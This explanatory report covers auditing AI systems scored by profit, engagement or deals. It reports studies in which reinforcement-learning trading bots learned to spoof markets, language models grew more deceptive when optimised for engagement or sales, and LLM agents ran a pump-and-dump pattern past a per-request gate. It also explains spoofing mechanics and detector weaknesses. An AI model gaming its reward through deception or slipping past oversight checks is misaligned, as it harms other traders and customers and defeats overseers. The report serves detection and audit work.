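# Auditing AI systems that are judged by profit, engagement or deals rather than by correct answers

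## What it means to audit a system that has no right answers

Auditing an AI system means comparing what it does with what it ought to do. This is simplest when there is an answer key. *Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (2026) notes that many systems have none, because the quantity in question is disputed or cannot be determined. The problem is especially acute for outcome-scored systems, which are AI systems whose operators judge them by a result they bring about, such as profit, clicks or the value of a deal, rather than by whether their outputs are correct. An overseer is anyone entitled to check such a system: a regulator, an exchange, an outside auditor, the operator's own compliance staff or an affected customer.

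Auditing is easier when a system has right answers, as it often does in medicine. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* reports on software used in Liberia to check photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease caused by diabetes. Human graders classified 11 of 1,198 people as having disease serious enough for referral. The software caught ten of the 11 and wrongly flagged four of the other 1,187. Eleven cases is not many, and graders make mistakes too, but there is no dispute about what an error is, so anyone can count the errors.

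The record of a trading bot's work is a list of trades and a profit. For a recommender (the software that picks the next video or post), it is clicks and minutes watched, and for a negotiation agent, it is the prices it got. These records show what the system obtained, but even a bad result proves little about the quality of its decisions, since a bot can lose money on a sensible trade.

### Two bots with the same profit

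Suppose two trading bots each earn 1,000 dollars a day, or 250,000 dollars over 250 trading days. One forecasts prices by reading crop reports faster than anyone else, and buys wheat before the price rises. The other already holds wheat and places large buy orders that it intends to cancel, which is called spoofing. Other traders mistake these orders for real demand and bid the price up, and the bot then sells to them and cancels the orders. Because the two profit records are identical, an auditor can't distinguish the bots using any statistic computed from them. Identifying who lost money doesn't help either, since both bots profited at the expense of other traders. They differ in how they did it. The forecaster had better information than the people who sold to it, while the spoofer faked the demand that its buyers relied on.

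Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, compared two hand-written trading policies in a simulated stock market. The honest policy made 517 dollars a day on average, and the spoofing policy made 48,627. Even with a gap that large, profit alone is weak evidence of spoofing, because an overseer rarely knows what an honest bot of equal skill would have earned. In the same simulation, a bot that Byrd trained to avoid spoofing made 21,871. The order sequences were far more informative than the profits. A detector that read twenty actions at a time gave the honest policy an average suspicion score of 0.000 and the spoofing policy 0.842, on a scale from 0 to 1.

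### Why training on a score rewards whatever raises it

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward. The program observes its situation, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that brought high rewards become more likely. The designers choose the reward, such as daily profit or minutes watched, but nobody tells the program which action was right. Goldstein points out in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that the resulting strategies are often ones the program's owners would not have envisioned.

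Q-learning is a common and simple form of this. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the total reward that will follow from taking that action in that situation, with later rewards counting for less. After each step the program updates the cell it has just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{next}} - Q_{\text{old}})$$

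Here r is the reward just received, Q_next is the best value in the row for the new situation, α is the weight on new experience and γ is the discount on the future. The program usually picks the action with the highest value (exploiting) but sometimes tries another (exploring), less often as the values in the table stabilize. Suppose a bot holds stock and its table values "place a buy order" at 10 dollars. It places the order and pays a 1-dollar fee, and the price rises, so that selling is now worth 50. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the value of placing the order rises to 10 + 0.1 × (−1 + 45 − 10), or 13.4, despite the fee. The formula doesn't include how the reward came about, so the arithmetic is the same whether the price rose by luck or because the order fooled someone.

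In Byrd's simulation, a Q-learner that could place, refresh and cancel orders, with profit as its only goal, learned to spoof and made about $121,000 a day at its best order size. A version that could only buy, sell or wait did not spoof and made $405 a day. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) required their learner to start and finish with no holdings, so any expected profit had to come from manipulating the price. It found profitable ways to do this without access to the equations behind the price, but failed when random price swings were large.

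Language models show the same tendency. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models to win over simulated audiences. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, and a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, even though the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. This behaviour is usually called specification gaming, which *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes as keeping to the letter of an objective while violating its spirit.

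All of these are simulations. They show that a score can reward deception, but they provide little evidence of how often deployed systems deceive. A high score also doesn't prove misconduct. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) had language models run competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year, scored on profit alone. They classed 12.6% of the 2,583 emails between the models as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims. But the models that earned the most when they ran such a business alone were no more or less prone to misconduct than the rest.

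### Manipulation, exploitation and hidden strategy

Manipulation means gaining by misleading others or by changing their beliefs or wants in ways that bypass their judgement. The spoofing bot is a clear case, but other cases are hard to tell from persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether an influence deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason, and treats deception as a special case. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) show how much this test leaves unsettled. Patients may agree to an operation more readily if the surgeon gives the survival rate instead of the death rate, though both figures are true. Graphic pictures of smokers' lungs appeal to the emotions without necessarily adding information, but they are not obviously manipulative. People commonly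 call nagging manipulation, even though it hides nothing.

Auditing software for manipulation also raises the question of intent. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort competing definitions of manipulation by four ingredients (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and find no consensus on which of them a definition needs. Auditors who report manipulation therefore have to state their definition, because a true statement framed to frighten will count under some definitions, while a false statement will count under nearly all.

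Exploitation means using another party's ignorance, weakness or lack of alternatives to gain at its expense. The victim may understand the deal perfectly, like the lost hiker in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) who pays 1,000 dollars for a bottle of water in the desert. The entry also explains why a lopsided split of the gains can't be the test for exploitation. If the hiker values staying alive at a million dollars, the hiker gets 99.9% of the joint gain, and by that test is exploiting the seller.

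Hard bargaining is difficult to separate from exploitation for the same reason. Suppose a phone's owner will accept no less than 100 dollars and a buyer will pay no more than 200. These limits are called their reservation values. A negotiation agent that buys the phone for 110 captures 90 of the 100 dollars at stake. Many people would call that skill. They might change their minds if they learned that the owner would normally have held out for 1,000 and accepted so little only because a burglary had left her in urgent need of cash, which the deal record would not show.

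A hidden strategy is a pattern of behaviour that raises the score and that neither the operator nor the system discloses. Such a strategy is not necessarily wrong. The wheat forecaster's method, for example, is probably a trade secret, and people disagree about how much of it an operator should have to disclose. Sometimes the operator doesn't know about the strategy either. The owner of Byrd's Q-learner would have seen only a healthy profit. Finding a hidden strategy is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't by itself establish manipulation or exploitation.

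### Four benchmarks in place of truth

Without an answer key an auditor needs a benchmark, meaning some other standard of comparison. Four are in use.

A published rule is the most straightforward benchmark. If an ad platform announces a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays only what was needed to beat the runner-up, then a winner who paid 3 dollars when the runner-up bid 2 has evidence that the platform broke its rule. This benchmark gives a definite verdict, but conduct can fall outside the rule's wording. American law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order, and Byrd points out that the regulator's guidance exempts merely reckless trading, so a bot that learned to spoof without being told to may not have broken the rule.

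The competitive outcome is what prices or profits would be if rivals competed. Economists usually compute it as a Nash equilibrium, in which no participant can gain by changing its behavior alone. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, use a model market with two traders who share private information about an asset. Trading harder earns more but moves the price against them. In equilibrium, each trades at an intensity of 0.71. If both reduced their intensity to 0.53, they would jointly earn an eighth more, but each could then earn more by trading harder alone. An auditor can place actual trading on a scale from 0 (equilibrium) to 1 (cartel).

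This approach is attractive because it needs only a good model of the market, not access to the software. But the level of an outcome does not reliably show what conduct produced it. Tran and Yu found bots that earned cartel-sized profits while each followed a fixed pattern and did not react to the others. This is not collusion, in which rivals hold back from competing because whoever breaks ranks can expect punishment. Conversely, *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) constructs a profitable collusive scheme that leaves price levels exactly competitive, and tests of the price level flag it no more often than they flag innocent firms.

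A counterfactual is what would have happened had one thing been different and all else the same. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose comparing how users' preferences shift under a recommender with how they would have shifted without it. This isolates the recommender's effect, so changes that would have happened anyway don't count against it. But the auditor can't observe what would have happened without the recommender and has to estimate it, and the choice of baseline can determine the audit's result. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that the user's starting point is a poor baseline, because people change without anyone manipulating them and a news feed that informs its readers changes their beliefs for the better.

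The remaining option is to judge the system by whether the affected person would approve after learning what it did and having time to think. This can catch harm that breaks no rule, such as hours of viewing that the viewer regrets. But the person's judgement may be unreliable. People misunderstand how these systems work, and merely asking whether a system changed them can lead them to say yes. A person whose wants have shifted may also sincerely endorse the shift.

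### What an overseer can get hold of

The choice of benchmark depends heavily on what the auditor can access. Auditors with the least access see only outcome records, such as prices, trades, clicks and signed deals, which vary a lot in detail. Public market data is anonymous, so an outsider cannot link one trader's orders into a sequence, which is why Byrd had to work in simulation. A company that deploys another firm's model usually has more evidence. It lacks the model itself but holds prompts, logs and traces of the agent's actions, which *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes as grey-box evidence.

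An overseer can experiment on a live system from outside by acting as a customer, placing bids or opening test accounts, and observing how the system responds. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at minimum be able to query a system, because queries yield concrete evidence about that particular system. However, the live system may keep learning during the experiment, and other customers are acting on it too.

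An overseer can test a frozen copy, one that has stopped learning, in any situation and as often as needed. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) examines pricing programs this way, by mapping how they respond to each combination of prices. It also reports that collusion broke down when programs that had learned to collude faced unfamiliar rivals, so a frozen copy's behaviour depends on which rivals it is tested against.

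A cloned environment copies the surroundings as well. Tran and Yu duplicate a running market, including its agents, their histories and all future random draws, then change one action in one copy and compare the results. This is about as close to observing a counterfactual as anyone gets, but it works only when the surroundings are software. It also depends on untouched copies behaving the same way. They gave the same answer in 94–98% of calls when Tran and Yu ran the models themselves, but in only 23–45% through OpenAI's interface, which adds noise to every comparison.

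The deepest level of audit access covers model internals and company documents. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls full access to a model's weights and internal activity "white-box" access, and access to information about its development and deployment "outside-the-box" access.

Whether an audit needs deeper access depends on what it is checking. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained simulated auditors on small classifiers. More queries and a larger analysis model helped much more than access to the internals when the auditors estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups. But when they tried to catch a developer who passes off the model's answer to a different question as its answer to the auditor's question, auditors who saw only the answers did no better than chance, however many they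 collected. Auditors who could also see the internals did better.

Companies resist granting such access to protect trade secrets and private data, and the access they do grant can be uneven. Goyal and colleagues recount that after autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They spent six days in OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

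### How often a test is wrong

Two rates measure the accuracy of any test an overseer runs. The false positive rate is how often the test flags innocent conduct, and power, which doctors call sensitivity, is how often it catches the conduct it looks for. In the Liberian study, the false positive rate was 4 in 1,187 (about 0.3%) and the power was 10 in 11 (about 91%).

A test whose error rates sound good can still produce mostly false accusations when the conduct is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 trading bots manipulate the market, and a test has 90% power and a 5% false positive rate. It flags 18 of the 20 manipulators and 49 of the 980 other bots, so nearly three in four accusations are false. If a stricter threshold cuts the false positive rate to 0.5% and the power to 60%, the test flags 12 manipulators and about five other bots, but misses eight manipulators.

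The better setting depends on what happens after a flag. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, the eye-screening software caught all 25 patients who needed referral but also flagged 246 who did not. That many false flags is tolerable if a flag only means that an ophthalmologist takes a look, but flags this unreliable would be a poor basis for fining trading firms.

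Those rates came from checking the software against doctors. For an outcome-scored system, the auditor has to create the known cases by building some bots that manipulate and some that don't, then run the test on both. Byrd did this for the spoofing detector, and the version used in the later experiments made 36 false alarms and one miss on roughly 520,000 action sequences held back from training. But every spoofing sequence in that set came from variations on a single hand-written strategy, so we can't tell from these figures how well the detector would catch a spoofer of a different design.

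## How market surveillance finds manipulative trading

Stock exchanges and financial regulators looked for manipulative trading long before AI systems engaged in it, and their methods work much the same way whether a person or a program places the orders. Surveillance staff record every order, run automatic rules over the records, sort the alerts, reconstruct suspicious episodes, look for evidence of intent and refer the strongest cases for enforcement.

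### A spoofing episode, order by order

An exchange's order book lists all standing offers to buy (bids) and sell (asks). Many traders use it to gauge supply and demand, and spoofing exploits this. Wang (2023), in *Combining Agent-Based Simulation and Adversarial Learning to Detect Market Manipulation*, gives an example in which the best bid is for 3 units at 101.01, followed by bids for 2 more at 101.00. A spoofer then bids for another 200 at 101.00. Everyone can see the new order, but sellers will reach it only after filling the five units ahead of it.

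The table below continues the example with invented times and trades. The spoofer, T, wants to sell ten units for more than the 101.01 on offer.

| Time | What happens | What the order book shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | T offers 10 units at 101.05 | Bids for 34 units, 57 for sale |
| 50 ms | T bids for 200 units at 101.00 | Bids for 234 units, 57 for sale |
| 60–300 ms | Other traders expect a rise. They buy the 28 cheapest units, then T's 10 | Cheapest unit for sale now costs 101.10 |
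| 310 ms | T cancels the bid for 200 | Bids for 34 units again |
| 500 ms | The apparent demand has gone and the price slips back | Roughly the starting position |

T gets four cents more per unit than the best bid at the start. If each unit is a contract for 1,000 barrels of oil, that comes to 400 dollars, and a program can repeat the trick all day. Michael Coscia, a futures trader whom an American jury convicted of spoofing in 2015, used it both to buy and to sell. Wang reproduces an animation by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in which Coscia's program buys with the help of fake sell orders and then sells with the help of fake buy orders, in little more than half a second.

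Layering is the same scheme with several fake orders at different prices. *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (Kularatnam and Stathaki, 2024) quotes the definition that ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, uses for both: a trader submits multiple orders on one side of the book, intending to trade on the other side, and removes them after the trade. In self-trading, or wash trading, one owner is on both sides of a trade, which makes a market look busier than it is.

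None of the actions in the table is improper on its own. Traders routinely place large bids and cancel them, often because the news has changed. Byrd points out that buying, placing several bids, selling and then cancelling the bids looks like spoofing, but the same actions in another order do not. Surveillance therefore has to examine sequences of orders from the same trader.

### Recording every order

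A record of completed trades would show the episode above as a run of purchases at rising prices, without T's bid for 200 units, because that bid never traded. Byrd cites an experiment by Leangarun and colleagues in which a neural network given only completed trades could detect a pump-and-dump, where manipulators drive a price up and sell to the people who follow, but could not detect spoofing.

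In the United States, the Consolidated Audit Trail records orders for shares and listed options. Brokers and exchanges report every time they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order, and the database links these reports to a customer identifier. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered its creation in 2012, two years after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators had needed almost five months to explain the crash. The trail does not cover futures, so investigators use the exchanges' own records for those.

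EU rules require trading venues to keep order records for at least five years. If an algorithm chose the investment or handled the execution, the record must include a code identifying that algorithm, so an investigator can separate one bot's orders from those of the firm's other bots and its human traders. This is very useful for auditing AI, but the code does not necessarily show which version of the program was running, and a self-learning bot may behave quite differently from one month to the next.

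Surveillance also depends on accurate clocks. In the example, T cancels ten milliseconds after the last sale. If two exchanges' clocks differ by more than that, an investigator who combines their records can't tell whether a cancellation on one came before or after a trade on the other.

### Turning records into alerts

A simple spoofing rule flags an account when it places an unusually large order on one side of the order book, trades on the other side while that order stands, and cancels the large order soon afterwards. A layering rule measures the combined size of several orders, and a self-trading rule checks whether the buying and selling accounts have the same owner. Staff decide what counts as "unusually large" and "soon", often by comparing the orders with past trading in the same stock.

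These rules flag plenty of honest behaviour. Market makers, firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell, cancel most of their orders because they keep updating their prices. A fund may cancel a large bid because it has bought what it needed elsewhere.

A trained detector can learn the pattern from examples instead. Byrd tested which features of an order such a detector needs. A neural network given only prices raised 294,816 false alarms on about half a million sequences. That number fell to 556 when the network was given only whether each action placed or cancelled an order, and to 88 when it was also given whether the order was to buy or to sell. The pattern of placing and cancelling therefore carries most of the information, at least in Byrd's simulation. It would probably be less revealing in a real market, where market makers cancel orders constantly.

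### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an exchange records 10 million order sequences, of which 100 are manipulative. A detector with 90% power and a false positive rate of 0.1% sounds excellent. It catches 90 of the 100, but it also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 10,000. The share of alerts that are correct is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

or roughly one in 112. If an analyst spends 15 minutes on each alert, checking them all takes about 2,500 hours. For half the alerts to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

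For the same reason, figures from a test set can mislead. Spoofing made up 3.2% of Byrd's sequences, and 99.8% of the chosen detector's alerts were correct. Its false positive rate was about 0.007%. With the same error rates on the exchange's 10 million sequences, it would raise about 700 false alerts alongside 100 true ones, so one alert in eight would be correct.

Counting repeated alerts on the same account makes manipulators much easier to identify. Suppose the 10,000 false alerts fall at random on 50,000 accounts, an average of 0.2 each. There is then only about a one in ten chance that any innocent account gets five or more, whereas a manipulator responsible for 20 of the 100 sequences would get about 18. In practice, false alerts don't fall at random. A market maker whose normal business resembles spoofing may get hundreds, so analysts need to compare it with other market makers rather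 than with the average account.

### Triage and reconstruction

Kularatnam and Stathaki propose a way to triage alerts, that is, to decide which ones deserve an analyst's time. A simple algorithm labels past states of the order book as suspicious or not, and a neural network trained on these labels flags new suspicious states. Experts examine some of the flagged states, and the software then ranks the rest by their similarity to those the experts confirmed.

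The network had a reported accuracy of 91% on five stocks, but the correct answers came from another labelling algorithm, not from proven cases. The figure also measures only how well the network distinguished fake buying from fake selling in sequences already labelled as one or the other. Accuracy fell to 86% when the test included ordinary trading, which is what a surveillance team mostly sees. The F1 score, which falls when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms, was 46 out of 100. The ranking idea is sensible, but these results are only a first step towards showing that it works.

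For the remaining alerts, analysts replay the order book millisecond by millisecond. They check whether the price moved while the large order was open, who traded at the changed price, and whether the account did the same thing on other days. They would also like to know what the price would have been without the suspicious order, but they can't observe this in a real market. Wang therefore simulates a market with and without a spoofer and subtracts one set of prices from the other.

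The simulations also help identify who spoofing harms. In Wang's model, traders who learned from the order book lost money to the spoofer, while those who ignored it gained. Some traders then stopped using the order book, and prices became less informative for everyone. Byrd also found that spoofing hurt the fast traders who read the order book and slightly helped the slower ones, presumably because the fast traders had been exploiting the slower ones. An investigator who looked only for losses among small investors would have missed this harm.

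### Proving intent

T can still say that the bid for 200 units was real and that the price moved too far. To rebut this, investigators look for a pattern that changes of mind can't explain. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, Coscia's small orders traded about 36% of the time and his large ones 0.08%. His programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to work like a decoy.

Manipulation cases usually begin with a referral. EU law requires trading venues and firms that arrange or execute trades to report suspicious orders to their national regulator without delay, even if no trade resulted. In the United States, exchanges can discipline their members and refer cases to the SEC or, for futures, to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). These agencies bring civil cases, but only prosecutors can bring criminal cases, which require proof of intent beyond reasonable doubt.

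### What exposed three well-known cases

Navinder Sarao traded American stock-index futures from his parents' house in west London. His program kept several large sell orders a little above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they put downward pressure on the price but rarely traded. Prosecutors said that on the day of the flash crash these orders made up between 20% and 29% of all the sell orders in the order book. The exchange had already questioned Sarao about his orders that spring, but the official report on the crash did not mention him. The CFTC got its key lead in 2012, when another trader noticed the pattern while studying the order data and reported it. Police arrested Sarao in April 2015, almost five years after the crash, and he pleaded guilty the next year. He had left unusually clear evidence of intent, including an email complaining to a programmer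 that other traders kept hitting his "spoofs".

JPMorgan paid $920 million in September 2020, a record for spoofing at the time. Its traders had placed hundreds of thousands of deceptive orders in precious metals and US Treasury markets between 2008 and 2016. The CFTC found that the bank's surveillance system had raised alerts, the exchange had asked questions and one of its traders had complained internally, yet the bank failed to stop the practice. Former traders who pleaded guilty later helped prosecutors convict their colleagues.

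In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused Jane Street, an American trading firm, of moving an index of bank shares with real trades rather than fake orders, to profit from options whose value depends on the index. According to SEBI, on the morning of 17 January 2024 the firm bought bank shares and futures heavily, which held up the index, while taking a much larger options position that would gain if the index fell. It then sold the shares and futures. SEBI calculated that the firm lost about 7 million dollars on them and made about 88 million on the options.

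Press reports prompted that investigation by revealing in April 2024 that a lawsuit in New York between Jane Street and a rival concerned a lucrative strategy in Indian options. SEBI's interim order, issued 15 months later, barred the firm from the Indian market until it deposited about 567 million dollars, which it did that month. Jane Street maintains that it was doing ordinary arbitrage, trading on a gap between the prices of the shares and the options. It appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal in September 2025.

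These three cases may not be typical, since they are famous partly because they were large and slow. Byrd notes that the CFTC filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020 alone. But in all three famous cases, the information that exposed or proved the case came largely from people outside the surveillance system: a rival trader, cooperating former employees and journalists. If a bot taught itself to spoof, its operator might have no incriminating emails and no colleagues who knew.

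### Trading bots that learned to manipulate

Several experiments have produced bots of this kind. Byrd's simulated market contained 500 traders who bid almost at random, 500 who compared the price with their own estimate of the stock's value, and ten fast traders who predicted the price from the order book. Each version of the learning bot was run ten times, and in each run it trained for ten simulated days and then traded for ten more. The version that learned to spoof averaged 0.755 out of 1 on Byrd's spoofing recogniser, while the version that could not cancel orders scored almost zero.

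Byrd then used the recogniser during training, in two alternative ways. One reduces the reward for a profitable sale according to how suspicious the bot's last twenty actions look:

$$r' = r \times (1 - \Theta)$$

where r is the profit and Θ is the recogniser's score. A profit of 1,000 dollars with a score of 0.9 counts as only 100. The other method acts before the bot does. The software adds each possible action to the recent history, scores the result and makes the suspicious actions less likely. Adjusting the reward brought the average score down to 0.072, and filtering the actions brought it down to 0.043. Both versions still made roughly forty times as much as the honest strategies.

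Byrd concludes that the bots stayed profitable without learning to spoof. That may be right, but the same recogniser both trained and graded the bots, so a low score could also mean that they had found a kind of manipulation it couldn't detect. There is some reason to worry about this, because the fast traders lost about 84,000 dollars a day alongside the filtered bot, compared with less than 2,000 alongside the honest policy. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only inhibit behaviour the recogniser can detect. Testing the trained bots with a second, independently built detector would help to show whether they were manipulating the market in ways the first one missed.

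Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, studied a scheme closer to the allegations against Jane Street. A financial benchmark is a published figure, such as an index, that determines what other contracts pay. Their simulated manipulator traded in a market that set the benchmark and held a contract tied to it. Some versions followed simple fixed rules, and others used deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network. The manipulator did worse in the market but gained significantly more on its contract. Anyone on the other side of such a contract would lose, even without having traded in the market. Because a bot's losing trades can be the manipulative ones, an auditor needs a list of everything else the operator owns as well as the bot's trading records. Barr and colleagues cover the legal side in the companion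 article, *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied several bots that manipulated a price together. Goldstein explains that they gave Q-learning bots some ability to anticipate events. When good news raised the true value of an asset, these bots bought enough to push the price well above that value, then sold until the price returned to it. They profited at the expense of momentum traders, who buy because a price has been rising. The bots did not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. Simpler bots, which only reacted to past results, did not produce this pattern, although related experiments found that such bots could learn to collude.

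How far this applies to real markets is disputed. Goldstein argues that laboratory results are more credible for AI agents than for people, because the agents have no information about whether they are in a laboratory. That answers one objection, but the simulated market can still be unrealistic. If real momentum traders are fewer or more cautious than the simulated ones, pushing up the price may not be profitable. Large random price swings, which caused Tsaknaki and colleagues' learner to fail, could also make it unprofitable.

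### What order-by-order checks can miss

A scheme can also be spread over several agents, none of which does anything very suspicious on its own. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Says Yes*, ran a simulated exchange for ten language-model agents, with an automatic gate that judged each agent's financial requests before they went through. The gate could consult that agent's recent messages but not the conversation among all the agents. It withheld 9.3% of the 5,435 recorded requests, yet a pattern resembling a pump-and-dump still developed across a token's creator, a promoter and a follower. This is why an overseer needs to connect accounts, messages and holdings over time. The researchers had written manipulative roles for the agents, so the experiment does not show that agents invent such schemes.

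Other schemes involve no misleading orders. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a report by the Dutch financial markets regulator, describes how an account with about 1,100 followers falsely posted in April 2025 that President Trump was considering a pause in tariffs. The S&P 500 index swung from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4% within minutes. Traders and programs that acted on the post placed genuine orders, so a spoofing rule would not have flagged them. AFM suggests that surveillance will also have to cover the information that trading models use.

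Manipulators also adapt to detectors. Detectors have few confirmed examples of spoofing to learn from, and one trained only on old patterns may miss new ones. Wang therefore uses one model to disguise simulated spoofing as market making and another to tell them apart, repeating the process so that the detector trains on patterns not yet seen in a real market. As the fake orders came to look more like market making, they moved the price less and ran a greater risk of being filled. Even an imperfect detector may therefore reduce the harm by forcing manipulators to use less effective methods.

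### Why intent is a poor test for a learning system

Under American law, spoofing requires an intention to cancel the order. Investigators can infer a human trader's intention from emails, testimony and repeated behaviour. Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, argues in *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) that manipulation law has always assumed someone who intends to mislead the market, and that AI agents directly threaten this assumption.

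Intent is hard to establish for a bot like Byrd's Q-learner. Nothing in its table of expected rewards represents a wish to deceive, and its operator may have wanted only profit. One could say the bot "intends" to cancel an order because it reliably does so whenever the order is about to trade. An auditor with a frozen copy could test for this by presenting the same situation many times. But it is unclear whether a court would accept such a regularity as intent, or whose intent it would be. Language models do write out reasons, but AFM cites research in which they left out relevant details or rationalised questionable actions under pressure.

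One reply is to hold the operator responsible regardless of the bot's intent. AFM states that self-learning models do not reduce a firm's responsibility for how its systems behave. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2023 would have made anyone who deploys an AI system liable for its conduct unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Holding operators responsible gives them a reason to look for manipulation, whereas a test of intent can reward them for not knowing about it. Deciding which steps are reasonable is difficult. Byrd suggests that regulators recommend or require a set of different detectors. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) goes further, proposing four layers of oversight: controls alongside each model, supervision within the firm, monitoring by regulators across firms, and independent audits.

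The other reply is to judge conduct by its effects. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation already largely does this. It prohibits orders and other behaviour that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. Regulators can impose penalties under it without proving intent. This suits learning systems better, because an investigator can measure whether a pattern of orders misleads other traders. It still requires a judgement about what makes a signal misleading. For example, a pension fund that sells a million shares also moves the price, but its order isn't misleading because the fund really wants to sell.

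Neither reply deals fully with exploitation. AFM describes algorithms that learn to recognise when a large investor is partway through a big purchase, then buy before the investor finishes, raising the price of the rest. These algorithms use no inside information and need not send false signals, so a ban on misleading signals may not cover them. A rule against raising other people's trading costs would cover them, but would also catch much ordinary competition.

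### What regulators now require

In the EU, firms that trade by algorithm must already test and monitor their systems, keep records and be able to reconstruct trading decisions afterwards. Their algorithms must also not behave in unintended ways. A supervisory briefing by ESMA (2026), published in February, tells national regulators how to apply these duties and touches on AI. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* explains that firms must test that their algorithms do not contribute to disorderly markets or facilitate abuse. The briefing also considers who is responsible when a firm buys its algorithm from another company, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. The briefing is not binding, but CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what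 supervisors expect.

The AFM report of April 2026 likewise creates no new duties, but several of the priorities it sets out for debate would make audits much easier. Firms would record each version of a model, when they retrained it, any changes to its objective and any human interventions. They would also have to show that safeguards still work after retraining, which can weaken them. Every agent able to place or cancel orders would have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company answerable for it, and an agent created by another agent would inherit that agent's regulatory status. AFM also warns regulators not to rely on the constraints that firms build into their models, and advises them to monitor how the models behave in live trading.

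AFM says fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not yet widespread in capital markets. But small investors are starting to get access to it. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) reported in July that the American broker Robinhood had launched a service that lets AI agents place trades in customers' accounts, while the SEC and CFTC were still working out their frameworks for governing AI.

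## Testing price records for collusion

Sellers can collude on price without misleading anyone. Each posts a genuine price and honours it, but customers pay too much because no seller undercuts the others. The checks that catch spoofing would not detect this, so an auditor has to ask whether competing sellers would have charged those prices.

### The competitive price and the monopoly price

The competitive price is usually the price at the Nash equilibrium, and the monopoly price is what a single owner of all the sellers would charge. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives an example with two sellers, scaled up here to dollars. Each customer values each product at anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally likely, and buys whichever is the better bargain, or neither. A unit costs the first seller $10 and the second $20. They charge about $50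 and $55 if they compete, and about $60 and $66 if they collude.

The collusion index places the profits that sellers actually make between these two benchmarks:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_{\text{competitive}}}{\pi_{\text{monopoly}} - \pi_{\text{competitive}}}$$

An index of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. In the example, the two sellers together make about 27.3 dollars per potential customer when they compete and 29.2 when they collude. If they charged prices halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels, they would make about 28.7 dollars, which gives an index of 0.74. The index is well above a half because profits rise quickly at first as prices increase, then level off near the monopoly price.

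Researchers who simulate markets can compute the index because they chose the costs and demand. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* uses it to check whether other signs of collusion are reliable. In a real market, costs are usually private, and nobody observes how many customers would have bought at a different price. Wrong estimates of costs or demand can reverse the conclusion. If the two sellers' costs were about 26 and 38 dollars instead of 10 and 20, prices of 60 and 66 would be competitive.

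Demand is just as important. *The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing in Rental Housing* (2024), by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), uses estimates in which a 1% rent increase at one building reduces demand for its flats by 4.79%. The same increase at all buildings reduces demand by only 1.93%, because tenants have fewer cheap alternatives. In the simplest textbook model, the most profitable price is cost × e/(e − 1), where e is the percentage fall in demand when the price rises by 1%. For a flat that costs 1,000 dollars a month to provide, that gives a competitive rent of 1,264 dollars and a monopoly rent of 2,075. But CEA acknowledges that its estimates don't vary with the level of rents. The monopoly figure in particular assumes that tenants would respond to very high rents just as they do to current ones.

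### Petrol stations in Germany

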